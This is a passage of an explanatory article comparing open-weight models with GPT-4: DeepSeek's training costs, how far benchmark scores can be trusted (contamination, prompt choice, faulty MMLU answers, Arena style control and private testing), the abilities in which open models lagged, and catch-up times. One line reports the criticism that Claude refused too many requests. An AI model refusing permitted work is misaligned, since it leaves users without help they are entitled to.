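DeepSeek's report states that the total leaves out earlier research and the trial runs that tested architectures, algorithms and data. *How DeepSeek Did It* lists salaries, the cost of acquiring and labelling data, and failed training runs as further omissions. The 5,000 hours of post-training are also far too few to cover the development of the reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used. Someone who rented 2,048 H800s, the number in DeepSeek's cluster, for the 57 days that the total implies could repeat the run only if they already knew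 the design that the earlier experiments produced.

Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the cost of building the model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* disputed this, though a note added later acknowledges that DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself.

People often compared the figure with OpenAI's spending on GPT-4. When asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that he did not explain what he was including. He might have meant the final run alone, since renting 30,000 chips at $3 an hour for 50 days would cost $108 million, or he might have included experiments, staff and data.

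Meta's run is a better comparison because Meta published its chip-hours. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour, the final run for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million, or about 11 times as much as DeepSeek's. Both figures leave out research and salaries, and DeepSeek still needed a skilled research staff and a cluster of scarce chips.

### Five developers in four countries

By the end of 2024, Meta in the United States, Mistral AI in France, Cohere in Canada, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China had all released the weights of models that performed in the range of some version of GPT-4. The evidence for Cohere's model, Command R+, is much weaker and comes mainly from Arena votes.

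Even if Meta had kept Llama 3.1 405B private, people could still have downloaded Mistral Large 2 a day later, Qwen2.5-72B within two months and DeepSeek-V3 within about five. Mistral Large 2's non-commercial licence would have restricted businesses that followed it, but not researchers or anyone willing to ignore the terms.

These developers drew on each other's published research. Alibaba used GRPO, a method from a paper by DeepSeek researchers, and Alibaba's report cites Meta's work on Llama 3. If Meta had published nothing, the others might therefore have progressed somewhat more slowly. But no single developer could have kept GPT-4-level ability from the public by withholding its own weights.

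## How far could the test scores be trusted?

Nearly all the evidence that open-weight models reached GPT-4's level comes from benchmark scores and Arena votes, and both can make two models look more alike than they are. A developer can pick favourable test settings or train a model on text that includes the questions. A test may be too easy or contain too many mistakes to separate strong models, and voters may reward style over substance. Researchers who checked for these problems found serious distortions for some small models, but much milder ones for models near GPT-4's level.

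### Test settings

Jiang and colleagues report two GSM8K scores for the same base version of Mixtral 8x7B. It scored 58.4% with five examples in the prompt, and 74.4% with eight examples and a majority vote over eight attempts. Voting helps because a model's mistakes tend to differ from one attempt to the next. If four of the eight attempts give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one, the right answer wins the vote and the model gets full credit, although a single attempt would succeed only half the time.

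Mixtral trails GPT-4 by 33.6 points when both models get five examples, but by only 17.6 if a reader picks the table with Mixtral's higher score. The choice of table doesn't affect the comparison with Llama 2 70B, which Jiang and colleagues tested both ways. Mixtral and Llama 2 70B each gained exactly 16 points, so Mixtral led by 4.8 both times.

Giving every model the same prompt does not fully solve the problem, because some models cope better with a given prompt than others. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) ran GSM8K with two prompts. One contained five examples from GSM8K's training set, and the other used problems from elsewhere and a different wording for the answer. Llama 3 70B led GPT-4 Turbo by 1.6 points with the first prompt and by 6.0 with the second. A small DeepSeek mathematics model scored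 18.7% with the first and 76.0% with the second. The change of prompt can't have affected its arithmetic that much. The scoring software took the last number in each response as the answer, so it probably marked many correct responses wrong.

In Meta's MMLU results, whether Llama 3.1 405B beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on how the models are prompted. Claude leads by 2.6 points when the prompt includes five examples, but trails by 0.3 when both models reason step by step. 405B beats the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo in both settings, by 2.2 and 3.2 points. Meta also tried reordering the MMLU answers, replacing the letters A to D with symbols, and rewording the prompt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the base models' scores were very stable, especially 405B's, but Meta ran these tests only on its own models.

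### Overlap with the training data

Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and developers train on the web. A model that has seen a question with its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. To look for this kind of contamination, Meta searched its pretraining text for every run of eight consecutive tokens in each test question. It counted a question as contaminated if enough of its tokens belonged to runs that also appeared in the training text. It then compared the model's score on the whole test with its score on the remaining, clean questions:

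$$\text{estimated gain} = S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{clean}}$$

Meta chose the threshold for "enough" separately for each test, taking the value that gave the largest statistically significant gain.

| Test | Questions with overlap | Estimated gain for 405B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.3 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 52% | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 1.3 |
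| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.2 |
| MATH | 1% | −0.2 |
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval, MBPP | – | no usable estimate |

Subtracting the estimated gain on GSM8K would lower the base model's score from 89.0% to 87.7%, which hardly changes its standing against GPT-4. The paper reports no gain on MATH in either its text or its table, though it describes the overlap as high in the text and lists it as 1% in the table. The estimated 41-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard is difficult to interpret because only 5% of the questions were clean, and those may have been harder than the rest.

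The last row matters most for the comparison with GPT-4. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and both coding tests, so many questions shared eight-token runs with the training text that Meta could not find enough clean ones to compare. Some of those matches are surely accidental, such as a common phrase or a standard line of Python. The method also misses paraphrased questions. Meta removed benchmark prompts from its later training data too, but only where they matched exactly.

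### New problems

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote a new test, GSM1k, instead of searching for overlap. They paid people to write grade-school problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after this and later checks.

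Models could score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K because the new problems were harder, so the team compared the two sets. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems.

The table gives scores in per cent and drops in points. A negative drop means that the model did better on the new problems.

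| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8 | 89.5 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
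| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Scores for Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral AI's models dropped at almost every size. The Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The drops for the two Mixtral models are each small enough to be chance, so the evidence against them comes from the pattern across Mistral AI's models. Scores for models at or near the frontier, including GPT-4, hardly dropped.

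Llama 3 70B was 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4 on the old problems and 2.3 behind on the new ones, a change about as large as chance could produce. Mixtral 8x22B fell further behind, from 3.9 points to 7.7. Public scores therefore overstated how well these open-weight models compared with GPT-4 by roughly three or four points on this test, and by less with the second prompt.

Memorised questions seem to be only part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger score drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Mixtral 8x22B's base version assigned the lowest probability of any model and its chat version assigned the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without leaking any questions, by collecting training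 problems that resemble it or by releasing whichever version scores best.

The strongest models' scores may have dropped so little because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral AI model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone.

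GSM1k covers only simple arithmetic, and the study did not include Llama 3.1 405B. Meta tested its models on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems to make them harder, and they scored substantially lower than on GSM8K. Because the added difficulty could also lower scores, the drop can't show how much the models had memorised.

### Tests near their ceiling

On ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored between 96.4% and 96.9%. These scores show that all four can answer school science questions, but they are almost no help in judging which is best. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k once three open models from different families reached 95%, because they expected grade-school mathematics to be a poor test by then.

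Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, so the best models in Meta's table, which score just below 90%, may have less room to improve than their scores suggest. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark, or about 900 questions, is faulty. Some questions have no correct option or more than one, and others refer to a missing equation. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors, and many of those had the wrong answer marked as correct.

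A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score 93.5%. The true maximum is slightly higher, because a model can match a wrong answer key by luck or memorisation. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues treat as possible evidence of memorisation.

These errors mostly shrink the differences between models rather than favouring one model. The next table shows percentage scores on the five subjects on which Gema and colleagues re-evaluated the models, first for all questions and then for only the sound ones.

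| Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 → 93 | 60 → 86 | 60 → 93 | 60 → 91 |
| Logical fallacies | 92 → 96 | 87 → 99 | 87 → 100 | 88 → 99 |
| College chemistry | 60 → 76 | 55 → 75 | 53 → 76 | 61 → 71 |
| Professional law | 70 → 72 | 73 → 68 | 67 → 63 | 72 → 70 |
| Human sexuality | 86 → 91 | 91 → 43 | 90 → 93 | 91 → 96 |

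The rise of 405B from 16th place in virology to first, which Gema and colleagues highlight, is less dramatic than it sounds. Only three points separated first place from 16th on the full set, and the second ranking included just ten models, four of which tied for first. There were only about 43 sound virology questions, so 405B's seven-point lead over the June 2023 version of GPT-4 amounts to three answers.

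GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions but only 43% on the sound ones. Something probably went wrong in one of the test runs, because a model that missed only 9% of all the questions could not have missed more than half of the sound ones. Across the other four subjects, all four models average between 82% and 84% on sound questions. MMLU's mistakes therefore don't explain the parity between 405B and the GPT-4 models, though five subjects with fewer than 100 sound questions each are too small a sample to rule out a modest gap.

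Harder tests leave more room for models' scores to differ. Llama 3.1 405B leads GPT-4 Turbo by 2.2 points on MMLU and by 8.5 points on MMLU-Pro, which drops many of MMLU's noisy questions.

### Style and votes

Arena voters may prefer the longer or better-formatted answer even if it is no more correct. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced "style control", which estimates how much of a model's rating comes from presentation. The ordinary rating model predicts each vote from the difference in strength between the two models, β_A − β_B. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term for the difference in style:

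$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here *z* holds the differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists, and γ holds the weight of each. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. One unit of normalised length difference would raise an evenly matched model's expected vote share from 50% to 56%.

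| Model | Weights | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024-05-13) | Closed | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) | Closed | 11 → 9 | 9 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | Closed | 17 → 13 | 15 → 13 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 16 → 13 | 7 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
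| Grok-2 mini (xAI) | Closed | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS wrote in its summary that 405B rose substantially, but in its own table the model stays sixth overall and gains one place on hard prompts. Small closed models fell the most. Interconnects had already noted that GPT-4o mini tended to break its answers into lists. It had also noted that Claude refused too many requests, which these style features do not cover. As far as this method can show, neither 405B nor Mistral Large 2 owed its place to presentation.

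LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If a long answer wins because it explains its reasoning, the adjustment takes away credit for substance. Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* how the operators later extended the method to emotional tone and emoji.

### Private testing on the Arena

Style control cannot correct for developers choosing which ratings the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena contests and found that the operators had let a few companies test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

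Keeping only the highest rating inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because each rating includes some luck and the highest tends to include the most. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical models will be rated about 10 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena showed closed models to users more often than open ones, which gave the closed models' developers more prompts and votes to learn from. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. High Arena-Hard scores, such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, may therefore partly reflect training on Arena data, although the experiment did not involve either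 model.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the critics and promised improvements, but disputed some of their facts. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

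Eight of the study's 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had submitted Command R+. They disclose this and say their own experience submitting models prompted the research. The unequal access to data mostly favoured closed models, so it would have made open-weight models look worse in 2024. Meta is an exception because it also had private testing. But the 27 variants came months after Llama 3.1, so they are not evidence that Meta selected the 405B model's rating in the same way.

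### Which claims hold up

Llama 3.1 405B's parity with the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo is well supported. Its lead on MMLU does not depend on the prompt. Its lead on MATH is larger, and Meta found no benefit there from overlap between the test and the training data. The model also ranks above both the January and April versions of GPT-4 Turbo on the Arena, with or without style control.

These checks do not show whether 405B equalled GPT-4o. The two models tie for third on hard Arena prompts after style control, but GPT-4o ranks higher overall.

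Claims about smaller and earlier models should be trusted less. Llama 3 70B stayed close to GPT-4 on GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems, but that is an easy test. Even there, the chat version of Mixtral 8x7B scored 63.0%, while the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.0%.

Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 came out after most of these studies. V3's lead over GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench is the DeepSeek result least likely to be inflated by contamination, because the problems were at most a few months old when the model came out. V3's training data could still have included some of them.

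## In which abilities did open-weight models still trail?

By July 2024 an open-weight model had matched GPT-4 Turbo on most text exams. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still better than any open-weight model at several other tasks, including reading images, repairing large programs and recalling obscure facts. The table gives scores in per cent. All but the image scores come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

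| Ability | Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | An open-weight model level with GPT-4o by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | MMMU | – | – | 69.1 | 68.3 | December 2024 |
| Reasoning over long texts | LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 48.7 | 48.1 | 41.0 | December 2024 |
| Combining several documents | FRAMES | 70.0 | 73.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 | No model tested in 2024 |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 24.5 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | December 2024 |
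| Factual recall | SimpleQA | 17.1 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | No model tested in 2024 |
| Chinese exams | C-Eval | 61.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 76.7 | May 2024 |

### Images

Llama 3.1 accepted only text because Meta held back the parts that process images. Meta had trained an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and an adapter, a set of extra attention layers that feed those numbers into the language model. The adapter for the 405B model had about 100 billion parameters. Meta first trained it on about 6 billion image-caption pairs and kept the language model's weights frozen so that its text abilities would not change. In July 2024, Meta described the resulting system as still under development and not ready for release.

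Meta did publish test scores, in per cent. GPT-4V is the image-reading version of GPT-4.

| Test | 405B with adapter (unreleased) | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college problems with images, 30 subjects) | 64.5 | 56.4 | 69.1 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 85.8 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| AI2 Diagram (reading scientific diagrams) | 94.1 | 78.2 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.7 |

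Meta's MMMU scores come from 900 questions, so two models' scores could differ by a little over 4 points by chance. The unreleased model leads GPT-4V by much more than that and trails GPT-4o by slightly more, at 4.6 points. Meta could therefore build a model that read images at about GPT-4's level, but nobody outside the company could download one.

Meta released its first image-reading Llama models as Llama 3.2 in September 2024. The larger 90B model scored 60.3% on MMMU, almost the same as the 60.6% Meta had reported for the 70B model with its unreleased adapter. Alibaba made Qwen2-VL-72B available for download the same month and reported a score of 64.5%. In December, InternVL2.5-78B from the Shanghai AI Laboratory scored 70.1%, level with the May version of GPT-4o.

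### Speech

OpenAI built GPT-4o to take spoken input and answer aloud. Meta built a speech system for its 8B and 70B Llama models but did not release it with Llama 3.1. In Meta's system, a one-billion-parameter encoder, trained on about 15 million hours of recordings, turned sound into lists of numbers, which an adapter passed to the language model as if they were tokens. Separate software turned the model's text back into speech.

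The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. On a set of English audiobooks, the 70B system's rate was 4.4%, against 4.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 6.2% for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. On recordings in 34 languages, its rate was 8.2%, against 14.4% for a later version of Whisper. Meta published no comparison with GPT-4o, so these results cannot show how far apart the 70B system and GPT-4o were in conversation.

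People who wanted to talk to an open-weight model could still combine separate programs. For example, they could transcribe speech with Whisper, whose weights OpenAI had published, and send the text to Llama. But a transcript loses the speaker's tone of voice, and each extra program adds a delay.

### Long documents

Llama 3.1 405B accepted up to 128,000 tokens, as many as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million, so Google kept a clear lead for prompts containing large collections of documents.

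A model that accepts a long document may not be able to use everything in it. In the simplest test, the tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. All three Llama 3.1 models found it every time, wherever it was hidden. In the multi-needle version, Meta planted four facts and asked for two of them, and the 405B model rarely missed. A keyword-search program could do much of what these tests require.

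On InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions about whole novels, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o scored about the same. On open-ended questions, which are scored by word overlap with the official answer, 405B led by 30.5 to 19.1. That lead is doubtful, because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also beat GPT-4o, with 27.1, and is unlikely to understand novels better. The scoring probably favoured the way the Llama models worded their answers.

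405B did much worse on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions that require reasoning over long texts. It scored 12 points below GPT-4o and only 11 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. DeepSeek-V3 closed the gap to GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 48.7% against 48.1%. The test had come out only a few weeks earlier, so DeepSeek had little opportunity to train on its questions.

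GPT-4o kept its lead on the FRAMES benchmark. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3 as closely trailing GPT-4o and well ahead of the other models, but in its table V3 is 7.2 points behind GPT-4o and 0.8 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Repairing real software

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported bugs from public Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the bug report, and its changes must pass tests it has not seen. It has to find the bug among many files before fixing it, whereas each HumanEval problem requires only one short function.

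Llama 3.1 405B wrote functions almost as well as the closed models but was much worse at repairing projects. On a version of HumanEval in eight programming languages, it scored 77.2%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-4o and 81.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 24.5% of the problems, while Claude solved 50.8%.

DeepSeek-V3 solved slightly more problems than GPT-4o, though chance could explain the gap. It trailed Claude by 8.8 points, more than chance would usually produce. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), which describes a Stanford system for repairing software, also reports a lead for Claude. On 100 of the 500 problems, Claude solved 45.7% and V3 at best 39.7%. The system normally runs on Claude, which may have helped Claude's score. V3's API cost less than a tenth as much as Claude's, so a user could get many candidate fixes from V3 for the price of one from Claude, but would need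 a way to pick out the correct one.

On another programming test, Aider-Polyglot, V3 led Claude 49.6% to 45.3%, while GPT-4o scored 16.0% and 405B scored 5.8%. The models had to return their changes in a set format, so formatting mistakes may explain some of the low scores. Claude led V3 on an easier test from the same project, 84.2% to 79.7%.

### Training for tools

DeepSeek ran SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, software that takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing possible fixes and choosing one. OpenHands instead gives the model tools to open files and run commands, and lets it choose each step based on the previous output. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) collects results from both kinds of system. The table combines some of them with DeepSeek's own score for V3.

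| Model | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | OpenHands | 6.4% |
| The same model after SWE-Gym training | OpenHands | 20.6% |
| The same model after Skywork-SWE training | OpenHands | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Agentless | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | OpenHands | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 update | OpenHands | 38.8% |

Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, originally solved about one problem in 16. Further training on software-repair tasks raised its score sixfold without making the model larger, and took it past the original DeepSeek-V3, which has about 20 times as many parameters. The model must already have had much of the programming knowledge it needed, but too little training in using it over many steps. This is the best evidence that open-weight models trailed partly because their developers had trained them too little for work with tools. The training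 tasks resembled the test, however, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of work.

V3's solve rate was nearly 10 percentage points lower when it had to choose its own steps. The two systems also differ in other ways, such as how many attempts they allow, so not all of that loss comes from poor planning.

By 2026, DeepSeek was comparing its models with much stronger rivals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a test of 30 programming tasks from the company's own engineers. V4-Pro completed 67% of them, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. The three-point gap between V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 amounts to one task.

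### How long a task could models complete?

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model with tools and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The curve can be written as

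$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the model has a one-half chance of success. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. A horizon of nine minutes means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person nine minutes, however fast the model itself works.

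*AI Doubling Rate*, a course page, reproduces the values from METR's first set of tasks.

| Model | Weights | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | Closed | January 2024 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | Closed | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Qwen2-72B | Open | June 2024 | 2.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes |
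| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | September 2024 | 5.2 minutes |

In September 2024, Qwen2.5-72B matched the original GPT-4 and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. This supports the view that open-weight models had reached GPT-4's level in more than exams, though 18 months after its release. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier, had a horizon more than three times as long. METR has since adopted a larger set of tasks and corrected its calculations, so these estimates are useful only for comparing the models with one another.

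DeepSeek's models came closer to the frontier. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview on general tasks of this kind. METR rated it roughly level with the best models of September 2024. It also found R1 only marginally better than V3, so V3 had probably passed GPT-4o on these tasks by the end of 2024.

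METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs involve vaguer instructions and more background knowledge, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks.

User data may also have helped the closed models. OpenAI could study what people asked ChatGPT and where its answers failed, but Meta gets no such data from people who run Llama on their own machines. Singh and colleagues showed that training on Arena conversations could more than double a model's win rate on similar prompts. A shortage of such data would be consistent with Meta's human evaluation, in which 405B did worst against GPT-4o in coding conversations. But Meta and DeepSeek ran their own chatbots, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much it gained from its users, so this explanation has much weaker support than the one about tool training.

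### Factual recall

At the end of 2024, open-weight models trailed GPT-4o most in recalling facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. OpenAI kept a question only if two people independently arrived at the same answer, and the team estimates that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

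The question writers also checked four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This should have made the test especially hard for GPT-4o, which still led DeepSeek-V3 by 13 points and Llama 3.1 405B by 21. Its real advantage may therefore have been larger.

The percentage of correct answers does not show how often a model gave a false answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. Wei and colleagues combine the two measures into an F-score,

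$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where *R* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *P* is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude's June version 35.0, a much smaller gap than the one in correct answers. DeepSeek's table gives only correct answers, so readers cannot tell whether 405B usually admitted that it didn't know or made something up.

DeepSeek attributed V3's low score to its heavier use of Chinese training text. That explanation does not fit Qwen2.5-72B, another Chinese model, which scored 9.1% on the English test and 48.4% on the Chinese one. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than Qwen on both tests, with 17.1% and 50.4%, even though Chinese was not among the languages Meta supported.

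Size fits the results better. The three open-weight models rank in order of parameter count (72 billion, 405 billion and 671 billion). Wei and colleagues found the same pattern among closed models, where GPT-4o mini scored 8.6%. A small model can learn to reason well from more and better training text, but it has less room to store rare facts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so outsiders cannot check whether size also explains its lead. Users could make up some of the difference by having software look up the facts and add them to the prompt.

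### Languages other than English

Llama 3.1 supported eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. On Meta's machine-translated version of MMLU, averaged over the seven languages other than English, Llama 3.1 405B scored 83.2%, GPT-4 Turbo 80.2% and GPT-4o 85.5%. Meta did not publish scores for each language, so readers cannot tell whether strong results in French and German offset a weak one in Thai.

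Llama 3.1 405B trailed GPT-4o in Chinese, which was not one of its supported languages. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on English MMLU, but on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, it scored 61.5% to GPT-4o's 76.0%. DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese developer, scored 78.6% on C-Eval and was available for download in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. The gap therefore came from Meta's choice of training data, not from publishing weights.

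No Chinese company had a similar reason to concentrate on Welsh or Telugu. OpenAI tested the original GPT-4 on MMLU in 26 languages besides English, and reported 62.0% in Telugu and 85.5% in English. Meta published no comparable scores for languages outside its list, and warned that it had not tuned Llama 3.1 for them. Only 8% of 405B's training text was in languages other than English, so it probably trailed GPT-4o in most small languages, but these results are not enough to determine how far it trailed or when the gap closed.

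### A new gap at the end of 2024

While open-weight developers were catching up with GPT-4o, OpenAI moved ahead with models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Such reasoning helps most in mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 in December.

Epoch AI found that o1 outscored Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that was then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 points on the hardest level of MATH. Zhang and colleagues had found that earlier Phi models did worse on new arithmetic problems than on public ones, so the real gap may have been somewhat wider. DeepSeek-V3 came out later in December and scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's own tests, about 11 points below the 70% that Epoch AI measured for o1-preview.

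o1 was above GPT-4's class, so its lead was a new gap and does not mean that open-weight models had failed to reach GPT-4. In Epoch AI's runs on GPQA Diamond, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 21 points, 70% to 49%, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%. OpenAI's new model was as far ahead of its own GPT-4o as it was of the open-weight models.

Closed models led on the hardest MATH problems even without counting reasoning models. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model released a week after o1-preview, scored 58%, 10 points above GPT-4o. But the September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 67%, almost the same as o1-preview's 68%. The smaller, cheaper o1-mini scored 81%.

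## How long did it take open-weight models to reach GPT-4's level?

It took about 16 months, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Other reasonable choices of test, GPT-4 version and starting date give answers from six months to almost two years.

### How to calculate a catch-up time

A catch-up time is the lag for one fixed level of ability. The calculation has three steps:

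1. Choose a threshold, such as the original GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU.
2. Find the release dates of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it.
3. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

GPT-4 reached 86.4% on the day OpenAI released it, and Llama 3.1 405B passed that score with 87.3%. From 14 March 2023 to 14 March 2024 is 366 days, because 2024 was a leap year, and 23 July came 131 days later:

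$$366 + 131 = 497 \text{ days} \approx 16.3 \text{ months}$$

A small difference in scores can change the measured catch-up time by months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the original GPT-4 has 122 points and Llama 3 70B, released on 18 April 2024, has 121. With one more point, Llama 3 70B would have reached the threshold and cut the catch-up time to 401 days, or about 13 months.

The time taken also depends on the test. Mixtral 8x22B passed the original GPT-4's HumanEval score in April 2024, also after about 13 months, though this compares a chat model with a base model. On WinoGrande, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was still more than five points behind GPT-4 after 16 months.

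OpenAI had GPT-4 well before the public did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the end of GPT-4's training 218 days before its release, which would be early August 2022. Counting from then gives

$$497 + 218 = 715 \text{ days} \approx 23.5 \text{ months}$$

This is the time from when OpenAI had a model of this quality to when anyone could download one. It overstates how far Meta's researchers were behind OpenAI's, because Meta also took some time to release its model after finishing it. The 16-month figure is more relevant to people outside both companies, who couldn't use GPT-4 until March 2023.

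### Epoch AI's study

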